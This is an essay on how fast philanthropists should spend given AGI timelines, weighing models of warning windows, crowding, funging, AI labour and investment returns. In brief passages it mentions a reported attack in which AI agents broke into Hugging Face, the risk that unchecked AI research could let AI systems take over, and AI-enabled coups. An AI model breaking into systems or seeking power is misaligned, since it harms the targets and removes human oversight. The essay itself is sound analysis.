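Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, worked out a similar argument for AI that comes within 20 years rather than 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work on it adds about the same chance of success. An extra dollar then matters ten times as much if the total will be ten times smaller. He compared the two cases by multiplying three ratios:

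(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work if soon ÷ if later) × (total resources if later ÷ if soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford guessed each ratio. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made extra work aimed at early AI about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But the five guesses for the ratio of resources ran from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 instead of the median of 10 would make work aimed at later AI about twice as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

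Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today attracts proportionally more work later, and it favours the later case by about half. He thought the truth lay between the two models and recommended a portfolio of projects for both cases, with somewhat more attention to early AI than it was getting.

His argument supports spending some money now on work that would help if AGI came without warning, such as safety methods for existing AI systems. It does not show that funders should spend everything, since the same diminishing returns make the tenth such project less valuable than the first. AGI may also come too soon for a grant to make much difference. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that people have longer to build up resources and understanding when AGI is further off. It concludes that efforts to prevent AI from taking over probably matter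 most if AGI is two to ten years away. So a funder worried that AGI will arrive in the next twelve months should not assume that spending now would be especially valuable if it did.

### Money the window cannot absorb

A heads-up is a reason to hold only as much money as funders could use between the warning and AGI. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and is certain to get a warning, but good projects could absorb only $200 million in that time. Suppose also that the chance of AGI this year is 10%, capital grows by 5%, and money is worthless after AGI.

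Each of the first 200 million dollars is worth 1.045 if held, so the foundation should keep them. It could not use the other $800 million in the window. If held, each of those dollars has value only if AGI does not come, which makes it worth 0.945 on average, so the foundation should spend them now. If the window could absorb the whole billion, the foundation should hold everything.

The $800 million is *stranded capital*, money its owner could not use well in the time available. The foundation should treat it as if no warning were possible. If capital grew by 50% instead of 5%, the foundation should still hold all of it, because the money would be worth enough in the years without AGI to make up for the risk.

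With diminishing returns, a limit on how much money can be used after a warning can cancel the warning's effect. In the two-period model, with a 50% chance of AGI arriving, a guaranteed warning cut the share to spend now from 79% to 49%. If the window after the warning can absorb only a fifth of the foundation's capital, the share goes back up to 79%. The foundation would save the other 21% even without a warning, and that already covers what the window can absorb.

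Other funders' reserves count against the same limit. If ten foundations each hold $200 million for a post-warning period that can absorb only $200 million in total, $1.8 billion cannot be used in time. A foundation that plans to spend after a warning therefore needs to know how much the others are holding.

Wei Dai thought the same problem would arise even if the warning came years ahead. He was replying to a participant who believed that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources spent, however short the time. Wei Dai expected AI safety to have plenty of funding once the danger was clearer, but he thought money could not quickly produce qualified researchers, so extra money saved for that moment would do little good. He allowed that it might do more good today in another cause.

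Another participant compared safety research with software projects and guessed that output grows with time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, 100 programmers working for ten years would produce almost seven times as much as 1,000 programmers working for one year, for the same wage bill. But the commenter made an exception for problems that need a single breakthrough a small team could make. Funding ten times as many independent teams might then give nearly ten times the chance of success, and money saved for the window would still be useful.

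Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders could spend only about 10% of their capital during a fire alarm, with a plausible range of 1% to 50%. They used a fraction of capital, not a fixed sum, partly because funders may have trouble selling assets or making payments in time. In the two-period example, if the funder can use only a tenth of each held dollar in the window, even a warning that is certain to come raises the value of that dollar only from 0.945 to 0.955, so the funder should spend it now.

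In their own model, adding a fire alarm even raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, a result they thought might surprise readers. The likely cause is that earlier research and influence make money spent during the alarm more productive. A limit on spending during the alarm can't explain the increase, because it only makes a warning matter less.

### When front-loading follows

Funders have a stronger case for spending all or nearly all their money before any heads-up when more of these conditions hold:

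- AGI is likely within the year compared with what the money would gain by waiting. If no warning is possible and money is worthless after AGI, the chance has to be above about 5% when G is 1.05, and above 33% when it is 1.5.
- A usable heads-up is unlikely, or the window could absorb only a small part of what this funder and others are holding.
- Money left after AGI would do little good.
- The last dollar spent now does nearly as much good as the first, or other donors are about to fund next year's best projects.

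## The case for spending most of the money now

People who urge funders to spend quickly mostly argue that a dollar will do far less good in a few years than it does today, because funders will no longer be able to influence the future or because other donors will have much more to give. They seldom rely on a particular date for AGI. In the two-period model, their claim is that G, the value of a held dollar next year, is well below 1 even if AGI does not arrive.

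### While the outcome is still open

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued in *AI #181* in August 2026 that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should "spend down" their philanthropic money "as quickly as possible" to help it go well. He accepts that investing could make a donor much richer. But by then, he argues, humanity will either have lost, making money useless, or be winning and have plenty of it. In both cases, the best chances to change the outcome will have passed.

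ScienceMon drew a similar contrast between disaster and plenty, but wanted to aid sick and poor people while they still needed help. Mowshowitz is addressing donors who hope to influence which of these futures humanity gets, and a grant made after the outcome is clear would be too late to do that.

He leaves out the transition that Wagner expects, in which donors are richer and the outcome is still open. Suppose $1 billion would grow to $10 billion by the time the intelligence explosion is under way. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that money is useless by then, and a 20% chance that a dollar does as much good as it does today. Waiting would then do twice as much expected good as spending the billion now (0.2 × 10 = 2). With tenfold growth, spending now is better only if a later dollar does, on average, less than a tenth as much good as a dollar today.

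Mowshowitz thinks later money will be "vastly less impactful", but he gives no figure. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that once software in data centres can replace human workers, people with capital will be able to buy far more real-world results, while people without it will lose influence.

Carol N, who also favours faster spending, thinks Mowshowitz and MacAskill disagree partly because they have different goals. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees with him has less reason to hurry, and may see more clearly how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion has begun.

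Mowshowitz also objects to buying shares in AI companies, because doing so may speed up what these donors fear. They could hold other assets, but would then give up the high returns that make waiting attractive. He allows donors to hedge across different possible futures, so he does not argue for spending every dollar at once.

In the same issue he calls the aftermath of a July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, the "clearest fire alarm yet". But the attack gave no indication of when AGI would arrive, so it was not an advance warning.

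### Competition from new donors

Carol N wrote her reply to MacAskill for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. The 5% that she contrasts with her own 30–50% is second-hand, since it comes from an unpublished draft that Forethought showed to Manifund and a few others. If capital did not grow, spending 30–50% of it between August 2026 and the end of 2029 would require spending about 10–18% of what remained each year, while spending 5% would require about 1.5% a year.

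Her main argument is that other donors' money will grow as fast as anyone's investments. Most future donors who expect AGI soon already hold their wealth in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Many have promised to give money away but have not been able to sell their shares. A donor who buys AI shares and waits therefore does not become richer relative to them.

In her example, a donor could spend $1 billion this year, providing half of all funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. She supposes that by then $100 billion a year of new giving will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's own growth therefore gives no advantage, and the donor will provide only 1% of the total. If the good a donor does is proportional to their share of funding, waiting does a fiftieth as much good.

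Under *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of good, so the good a gift does is proportional to its share of that funding. If funding rises tenfold, the last dollar does a tenth as much good under logarithmic returns, but about a third as much under square-root returns. The later gift then does 10 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.45, times as much good as spending $1 billion today. Waiting is still worse under square-root returns, but by less than under logarithmic returns.

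| How returns diminish | Good done by the last dollar if funding rises tenfold | $10 billion later, compared with $1 billion now |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% of what it was | 10 times as much good |
| Slowly (good grows with the ¾ power of spending) | 56% | 2.1 times |
| Square-root | 32% | 0.45 times |
| Logarithmic | 10% | 0.02 times |

In these figures, every dollar of a gift counts as doing as much good as the last one. Waiting looks worse if we value each dollar of today's $1 billion separately, since that is half of the field's money. Spending it now then does nearly 70 times as much good as waiting under logarithmic returns, and 2.6 times as much under square-root returns. In the first, simpler calculation, waiting and spending now are equally good if the last dollar does about 43% as much good after a tenfold rise in funding as it did before.

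Funders could see which row is most accurate by looking at what happens when budgets grow. If spending doubles, the weakest grant should do half as much good as before under logarithmic returns and about 70% as much under square-root returns. A grantmaker could score its best rejected applications each year to see what more money would have bought. It could also ask outsiders to judge the results of its strongest and weakest grants without telling them which were which. Returns might look worse after a sudden increase than they would if organisations had years to prepare, so funders would also need evidence from slow growth.

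For global health, Davidmanheim (2026) guessed in *$1 billion is not enough* that GiveWell could use ten times as much money if it accepted a cost of $6,000 per life saved instead of about $5,000. The last dollar would then do only 17% less good. If returns kept diminishing at that rate, waiting would do about six times as much good in Carol N's example. But nobody has tested the guess, and her example involves a 500-fold increase. *Despite billions of extra funding* argues that returns probably diminish faster for work on the long-term future, so crowding may give AI safety funders a stronger reason to hurry than it gives bednet funders.

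Her figure of $1 trillion a year is also uncertain, and is about 27 times Ransohoff's minimum estimate of new giving from AI wealth. If the donor's cause received $100 billion a year, waiting would do one-fifth as much good as spending now under logarithmic returns, and about 40% more good under square-root returns.

The example also assumes that a gift's value depends only on how much others give in the same year. According to *Despite billions of extra funding*, donors concerned with the long-term future care more about the total spent on a problem over all time. If only that total matters, and it includes the later trillion, then $1 billion today makes up about a thousandth of it, while $10 billion later makes up about a hundredth. Waiting therefore does ten times as much good, even under logarithmic returns. The crowding argument then works only if early money can do things that later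 money cannot.

### Work that needs calendar time

Carol N argues that a new organisation needs years to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, build trust among its staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders, and that extra money later cannot replace those years. Funders need practice too, and the more they give now, the more results they can learn from. She doubts that a funder can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, though she mentions MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who did. Advisers also have to grow. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors on AI safety and nuclear policy, was hiring someone to manage its expansion from 35 to 70 employees, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 449*.

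Some physical work also takes years. Denkenberger, commenting on Carol N's post, gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI gets close, so this work has to happen well before AGI arrives.

MacAskill accepts part of this argument. He thinks the best use of money now will often be to help a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that such preparation looks much like ordinary grantmaking. A grant to a new research group, for example, pays for research and creates an organisation that can use more money later.

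The essay calling for "unhobbled" donors wants people who give quickly and do not insist on a tax deduction or a safe reputation. Its author expects large new funders to start by choosing among existing organisations, so whoever funds a project's first year can influence where much larger sums go. Existing large funders are often slow to provide this early funding, and good projects may wait three to six months for a decision. Some organisations also need independent donors. For example, METR, which tests AI models, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the maker of ChatGPT.

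The essay also predicts that the new money will arrive slowly, partly because Anthropic's employees have to wait months after its stock market listing before they can sell shares. Transformer's *Think people hate AI now* reported that the listing was planned for late September or early October 2026, so much of that money may not reach charities before 2027. In the meantime, employees could borrow against their future giving or agree a swap, in which another donor funds AI safety now and they support that donor's favourite cause later.

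An early grant can do more good than investing the same money to give later. Suppose $1 million starts an organisation that can use $50 million three years later and does 20% more good with it than the next-best recipient would. That gain is worth $10 million in later grants, so starting the organisation is better than investing the $1 million unless the investment would have grown more than tenfold. If half of such organisations fail, the threshold falls to fivefold.

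But starting 200 organisations this way would cost only $200 million. That is a good reason to spend early, but it does not justify a foundation with $10 billion spending half of it early. The unhobbled-donors essay, written by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, expresses high confidence that donors should front-load their giving but less confidence about by how much.

Carol N also distrusts a plan that relies on AI to do the work later. MacAskill suggests that a donor might eventually let an aligned AI run a foundation. She objects that handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. The plan looks circular when the money is meant to make AI trustworthy, because the donor would already need a trustworthy AI to carry it out. Circularity is less of a problem for something like vaccine research that people can check. Carol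 N would rather make more use of today's AI while people still have some control.

### Where large sums could go today

According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks donors should take the good opportunities that exist now, which may amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She thinks donors can do better, and her main example is American elections. By her figures, people will spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably much more in 2028. Having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion could be extremely valuable.

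The $20 billion is her own figure, and it measures how much others are spending rather than how much good a new donor could do. By her reasoning about shares of funding, an extra dollar in a $20 billion contest does a tenth as much as one in a $2 billion field, unless elections matter more. Direct gifts to campaigns are also capped, at $7,000 per donor according to the unhobbled-donors essay. Large donors can fund other political spending, but many hesitate to do so or don't want to give up a tax deduction. Still, elections set deadlines, and money that arrives after November 2026 cannot help that year's candidates.

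Carol N also suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's regranting programme, which would benefit her own side of the argument, or buying Hampshire College. She mentions these briefly as ways to spend a few hundred million dollars and doesn't estimate how much good they would do.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). That is less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI, which Davidmanheim valued at over $150 billion. Davidmanheim thinks the foundation should give tens of billions a year whatever happens to the company. If OpenAI keeps growing fast, the foundation can give away far more than 5% a year and still get richer. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the foundation will be very rich but have little left to do. If the share price collapses, it will have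 lost money by not selling earlier.

A possible collapse is a reason to sell shares, but the foundation could move the money into other investments instead of giving it away. Fast growth may be a reason to wait. Commenter Michael Townsend pointed out that many recipients would prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today. Davidmanheim replied that at that growth rate, giving $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of the foundation's eventual wealth. Six yearly gifts would actually use up about a quarter, but still leave trillions of dollars, which Davidmanheim thinks the foundation would struggle to spend well.

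The possibility of transformative AI gives Davidmanheim a stronger reason for speed, and OpenAI's own forecasts support it. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, doubted that the whole board of OpenAI's foundation expects AGI as soon as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does. He also thought a new foundation would struggle to direct billions well, and suggested that it aim to give 5% of its assets a year by 2028. Davidmanheim considered that far too slow, since the foundation could give through GiveWell and other established organisations while it hired its own staff.

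### Gifts that replace money a large funder never spends

Small donors have another reason to think about how fast large funders spend, which Cook set out in *Calculating how much small donors funge with money*. If a small donor gives to a project that a large funder would have paid for anyway, the gift only replaces the large funder's money (this is "funging", from "fungible"). The project gets no extra money, and the large funder has more left. This does no harm if the large funder later spends the money on something just as good. But if AGI comes first and makes the money useless, the small donor's gift has achieved nothing.

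In Cook's model, the project does a units of good per dollar. The large funder spends a fixed fraction f of its starting capital each year, and AGI arrives after t years. A small donor's dollar then does this much good:

a × min(f × t, 1)

The second factor, which cannot exceed 1, is the share of its capital that the large funder has spent by the time AGI arrives. If the funder spends 5% of its starting capital a year and AGI arrives in ten years, it will have spent half. A small donor should then prefer a project that the large funder won't support to one that it will, provided the first does more than half as much good per dollar as the second.

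Cook applied the model to Open Philanthropy's global health spending and found that a small gift to GiveWell's top charities did only 55% as much good as it seemed to, assuming a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. The figure fell to about 35% when those dates were moved up to 2027 and 2030. GiveWell's recommendations were then about seven to eight times as effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Cook advised small donors to look for projects five to seven times as effective as GiveDirectly. Such projects would not be effective enough for Open Philanthropy to fund, but supporting them would do more good than replacing money it would otherwise have given.

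Cook was confident that this effect was real, but thought it was probably smaller than the model's estimate. The result depends heavily on the large funder's spending rate. Open Philanthropy had put its best rate for such charities at 8–10% of relevant assets a year, but Cook guessed that it had historically spent 2–5%. Open Philanthropy's much larger budget for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 should make the effect smaller.

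The model also assumes that the large funder never speeds up as AGI approaches. In reply to a comment, Cook added to the model a chance, centred on 40%, that AI would change the world slowly enough for funders to keep giving after AGI arrives. This raised the value of a small gift by only about 5 percentage points. Whatever its exact size, the effect gives small donors a reason to fund projects that large funders avoid, such as political work or untested organisations.

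### How much to spend now

A further calculation shows how much donors as a group should spend now, given crowding and the risk that money will later be useless. Suppose they have $100 billion in total, which they can spend now or hold until it grows tenfold. They do the most good by dividing it so that the last dollar spent now does as much good as the last dollar held.

| Chance that money is useless later | Share to spend now, logarithmic returns | Share to spend now, square-root returns |
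|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 29% |
| 80% | 83% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% | 91% |

Under square-root returns, donors as a group should spend most of their money now only if the chance that their money becomes useless is above about 68%. Under logarithmic returns, any chance of this is enough. In both cases, spending everything is a mistake because returns diminish.

As in the two-period model, one donor may be right to spend a larger share now than the group should. Even in the least urgent case in the table, the group should spend $9 billion now. If donors are spending only $2 billion because most cannot sell their shares yet, a donor with $1 billion in cash could spend all of it and the field would still have too little. If a foundation with $20 billion did the same, it would push spending well past $9 billion, although under logarithmic returns the field could still use more.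 These results assume that each period has its own opportunities. If only total spending over time matters, even the small donor should wait for the money to grow, unless the money is very likely to become useless.

Carol N's own recommendation for large donors would leave at least half of their current budget unspent at the end of 2029. If that half had grown tenfold by then, they would still have five times the original budget to give.

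## The case for holding money until AI can do the work

Carol N argues that large donors should spend up to half of their current budget by the end of 2029. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think they should spend very little by then, because they don't regard AGI as a deadline. In their July 2026 podcast, an informal conversation about early-stage research, they argued that donors should spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion. On that view, a foundation that still has its money when AGI arrives has reached the period it was saving for.

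Forethought's summary of the conversation gives four main reasons to hold money until AI can do the work. The money may have grown tenfold to a hundredfold by then. AI will be able to do work that organisations now struggle to hire people for. Abundant intellectual work will change what things cost. And large institutions will adapt slowly, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster.

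These effects multiply. If a fund grows tenfold and each dollar then buys five times as much useful work, each dollar saved buys what fifty dollars would buy today. Ignoring diminishing returns, waiting would do five times as much good on average as spending now, even with a 90% chance that nothing useful remained to buy. This is why MacAskill and Davidson recommend patience even though they take short timelines seriously.

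### An earlier version of the argument

The 2019 forum post *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* reached a similar conclusion from investment growth alone. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over several years instead of in one sudden jump. The post assumed that publicly traded companies would lead the research and that their shareholders would receive much of the gain. If so, a donor could buy shares in those companies, or an index fund, and have far more to give later. For anyone who thought a fast takeoff more likely, the post recommended donating to AI alignment organisations now or training to work on alignment.

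One commenter replied that the gains might come too late to use. A common definition of slow takeoff is that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A donor who waits through those four years may have twice as much money but only one or two years left to spend it on AI safety.

Suppose a donor has $6 million to spend over six years, and the good done each year grows with the square root of that year's spending. Spending $1 million a year does 6 units of good. If the donor waits four years while the money doubles, then spends $6 million in each of the last two years, the total is only 4.9 units. The money would have to triple for waiting to do as much good as spending evenly. If it grew tenfold, waiting would do about 11 units, so waiting can still do more good despite the short spending period if returns are as high as MacAskill and Davidson suggest.

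A 2021 update to the post says its author had become confident of using the gains well enough, but doesn't explain how. One possible use is AI labour, because a funder might be able to buy a great deal of it very quickly.

### Buying AI labour

Today a sudden increase in funding can't buy much extra research, because organisations need time to find and train people. If an AI system could fully replace a researcher, a funder could pay for the computing time to run as many copies as its budget allowed, and stop paying when the project ended. If donors had $100 billion for AI safety and the field's organisations could use $2 billion a year, spending it all would take fifty years. With AI labour, it might take one or two.

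For this to work, AI has to replace staff almost completely. If AI does 90% of a project and people must do the rest, the same staff can handle ten times as many projects before hiring limits them again. That would be a large gain, but it wouldn't let a funder spend without limit.

MacAskill and Davidson would direct AI researchers to biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems). They would also direct them to neglected "armchair" fields such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). They call speeding up chosen fields "differential intellectual development".

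Cheaper intellectual work helps some of these fields much more than others. Suppose a vaccine costs $50 million in research and $50 million in trials and manufacturing. If AI cuts the research cost by 99%, the vaccine still costs $50.5 million, about half as much as before. A population ethics project, where almost all the cost is philosophers' time, would cost about a hundredth as much. Money held for AI labour therefore gains the most value in fields that need few experiments, materials or human volunteers.

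Institutions designed for slower progress may create further opportunities. A patent usually lasts twenty years, which would be a very long time if a century's worth of inventions arrived in ten. MacAskill and Davidson think the patent system would then stop making sense. While governments were still debating new rules, a foundation that noticed this early might pay for medicines that anyone could copy.

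But computing time may become expensive just when philanthropists want it. AI companies would need the same chips to improve their own systems, and they might refuse to sell their best AI to outsiders. A funder could partly protect itself by signing contracts in advance, or by owning shares in companies that profit when computing time becomes scarce.

AI companies may also do some of this work without donations. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. Donations would then add most in areas where companies have little reason to spend, such as population ethics or defences against pandemics.

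Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She thinks that perhaps a year or two later, AI systems could control enough machines to build and maintain the factories that make their chips. If people's influence fades once that happens, the best period for buying expert AI labour could be very short, though it might start earlier if weaker systems can do useful work.

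Somebody also has to judge what the AI produces. Cotra writes that AI companies using AI in this way face a dilemma, because checking everything slows the work down, but relying on unchecked work could give AI systems the power to take over. A foundation would face the same problem, and if it needed experts to check each result, it would again be short of experts.

This is also the strongest part of Carol N's complaint that MacAskill's plan leaves AI in charge. A foundation can pay for AI to do research and still decide which projects to fund. But that decision is less its own if its trustees can't follow the research and have to accept the AI's advice about what it means.

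MacAskill also worries about his own argument because large-scale philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which any amount of AI labour may be unable to speed up. Suppose a programme needs three years of analysis and two years of trials. If AI reduces the analysis to a month, the programme still takes more than two years. A funder who starts the trials now may be ready to expand when AGI arrives, whereas one who has only saved money will still have to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that people can't always rely on future AI systems to handle the challenges it describes.

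MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because such donors can put all their money into the best project available. Suppose that project does 20 units of good per dollar today, while a dollar held until the intelligence explosion will do 10. A small donor should fund the project now. A large foundation should hold its next dollar if it has already funded every project of that quality and that dollar would do only 2 units of good today.

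### Could the money really grow tenfold?

The yearly return a donor needs depends on how soon AGI comes.

| Years until the money is needed | Yearly return for tenfold growth | Yearly return for hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115% | 364% |
| 5 | 58% | 151% |
| 10 | 26% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 26% |

A donor who expects AGI in five years needs investments that grow by more than 50% a year even to reach the bottom of MacAskill and Davidson's range. They think such returns are plausible because markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI.

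Commenters on the 2019 post were sceptical. Investors have already bid up AI shares to reflect the profits they expect, so a donor earns unusual returns only by knowing something the market doesn't. A commenter on Manifund's copy of Carol N's essay similarly said that anyone who finds such returns easy to get should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Someone replied that Nvidia, Anthropic and some specialist funds were obvious investments for people who had taken AI seriously. Their past gains show that markets can underestimate AI for years, but not that today's prices are still too low.

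Long-term interest rates are one way to check what investors believe about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered two outcomes, economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction. People who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save now, so lenders would demand more interest. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise well before AGI comes.

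In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, which could mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within that time or that markets are badly underestimating it. The first explanation would remove the urgency from the debate. A donor who expects both AGI and extraordinary returns soon has to believe that markets are wrong.

Low interest rates are evidence that investors aren't confident transformative AI will arrive within thirty years, but investors could easily still see a 10% chance of it. Suppose a bond pays out once, in thirty years, and its owner would get no use from the money if transformative AI had arrived by then. If investors put the chance of that at 10%, the bond's price falls by 10%, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. At a 50% chance, the yield rises by 2.3 points.

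Newer evidence makes interest rates harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth.

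In a standard model, the fall would mean that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations in which investors become more optimistic about AI. The gains might go to rich households that save much of their income and lend it out, which would push interest rates down. Faster growth might also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, cites official American estimates that if growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, government revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would likewise raise revenue much more than mandatory spending, so lenders might accept a lower yield.

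Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet safe interest rates fall to near zero. The extra yearly return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. If that model is right, low interest rates are no evidence against AGI, and donors who own shares could do very well without knowing more than other investors. Even then, a 20% yearly return would multiply their money by only 2.5 in five years.

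Shares in AI companies may not rise as AI progresses either. Chow and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction lowers share prices, and that higher interest rates may cancel the effect of larger future profits. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) adds that companies selling what AGI needs could make huge profits, but only until competitors that also use AGI drive prices down.

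These shares might even be overpriced from a donor's point of view. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. If there is a 1% chance in each period of a sudden leap in AI, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly twice that of other shares. Buyers then accept a lower average return in exchange for the protection. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is weak evidence for it because AI generated most of the text and Chen warns in a preface that another of the results is wrong as written.

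A donor might accept that lower return too. Under a strategy called *mission hedging*, donors buy assets that pay most when they will most need money. Someone who expects to spend heavily if AI advances quickly can hedge with AI shares, even if those shares earn no more on average than other investments.

### Average returns and typical returns

"Tenfold growth" can mean either the average of the possible results or the result a donor is likely to get. Suppose market prices imply a 10% chance of AGI, but the true chance is 50%. An asset that pays $1 if AGI comes and nothing otherwise would sell for about 10 cents. A foundation that bought it would be equally likely to multiply its investment by ten or lose it all. The average return would be fivefold, even though neither outcome is.

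Diminishing returns make that gamble much less attractive than it looks. If good done grows with the square root of spending, the foundation does about 3.2 times as much good as it would by spending today if it wins, and none if it loses. The average is 1.6 times as much, whereas a certain fivefold return would do 2.2 times as much. The gamble also pays off only when other holders of AI shares have also become rich, which is the crowding that Carol N worries about.

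Diversifying reduces the chance of losing all the money but also makes a hundredfold gain less likely. A foundation should therefore judge a plan to wait by the good it would do across the whole range of returns. Multiplying this year's budget by the average return would exaggerate the benefit.

### What money could buy after AGI

High returns help only if the money is still useful later. ScienceMon and Mowshowitz expect money to be of little use after either catastrophe or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi similarly argue that ordinary investments may be worth nothing after human extinction or once everyone can consume as much as they like.

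Even in a world of plenty, some things would probably stay scarce, such as political influence and particular plots of land. People also might not share the new wealth evenly. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future where only a small elite has access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor could pay for everyone else's access, which might be among the best uses of money at that point.

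The case for holding money also depends on whether donors would still own what they had saved. There is reason to expect that they would, because laws and contracts usually outlast changes in technology and companies will need them to trade with each other. If ownership does survive, money could become more powerful than it is now because, as argued earlier, capital could replace human workers directly.

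Governments might still nationalise the leading AI companies, as one commenter on the 2019 post suggested, or tax them heavily to support people who had lost their jobs. Chen's model gives a reason to expect large transfers, because even a very wasteful system of redistribution could be worthwhile if AI makes the economy vastly richer. Such policies would shrink some donors' funds, but they might also achieve much of what those donors intended.

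A seizure of power would be worse. In a paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group or even one person could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires. Whoever took power this way would not need to respect a foundation's ownership of its shares. Spending to prevent a coup would protect the value of every other donor's savings, so it is a poor candidate for delay.

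Some people who expect AI to make space settlement possible also suggest using money to buy control of distant stars or galaxies. These resources are so vast that even a tiny share could support an enormous amount of good, and no ordinary charity could run out of uses for it. The plan works only if today's property rights survive, somebody has a right to sell such resources, and the buyer can enforce the purchase.

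Even if all that holds, a foundation's share would be small. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, a foundation with $1 billion owns 0.0002% of it. If that share grew a hundredfold, it would own 0.02%. Suppose it could turn that into the same share of all distant resources, and the other owners did nothing valuable with theirs. The foundation's share would then be worth as much as raising the chance that all of those resources are used well by 0.02 percentage points. A foundation that thinks it can raise that chance by more with $1 billion today would do more good by spending the money now.

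People may not come to own parts of space by buying them. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, estimate an 85% chance that whoever first expands industry into space gets a large lead that others could still close, and a 5% chance that they gain decisive power over everyone else. In the second case, nobody else could rely on being able to buy anything. Funding work on fair rules for space now might therefore do more good than saving to buy a share later.

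### Losing the money or its purpose

Funds can disappear long before AGI arrives. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the charitable fund its founders had financed collapsed with it. Grantees who had planned around that money had to find other donors. The new AI fortunes carry a similar risk from concentration, though not the same risk of fraud. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes an estimate of $40 billion a year in new giving as highly uncertain because it depends on the valuations of two companies. If those valuations fell sharply, many donors who had planned to wait would lose money at the same time.

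Donors may also change their minds about what to do with their money. Someone who becomes a hundred times richer could be strongly tempted to keep it. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind themselves, such as irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do.

A binding constitution creates a different danger if the foundation's purpose goes out of date. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill gave the example of ScotsCare, a charity set up in the early 17th century to help poor Scots in London. It made sense when Scots there were poor immigrants, but makes less sense now. Philanthropists call this the "dead hand problem". It normally takes generations to appear, but if a century of change happens in ten years, a foundation created in 2026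 could have an outdated purpose by 2036. Its founders would do better to set a broad aim and say who may reinterpret it than to name particular programmes.

These risks compound. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the fund survives, a 90% chance that its trustees keep to its purpose, a 70% chance that property rights hold, and a 50% chance that enough time remains to spend the money. If the four risks are independent, the fund has only a 28% chance of doing its work. If a dollar does as much good later as it does today, waiting would on average still do 2.8 times as much good as spending now at tenfold growth, but only 0.85 times as much at threefold growth. Unless AI labour also makes each dollar much more productive, the case for holding most of the money therefore depends heavily on the size of the returns, which is the hardest part to verify.

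### Surviving and doing well

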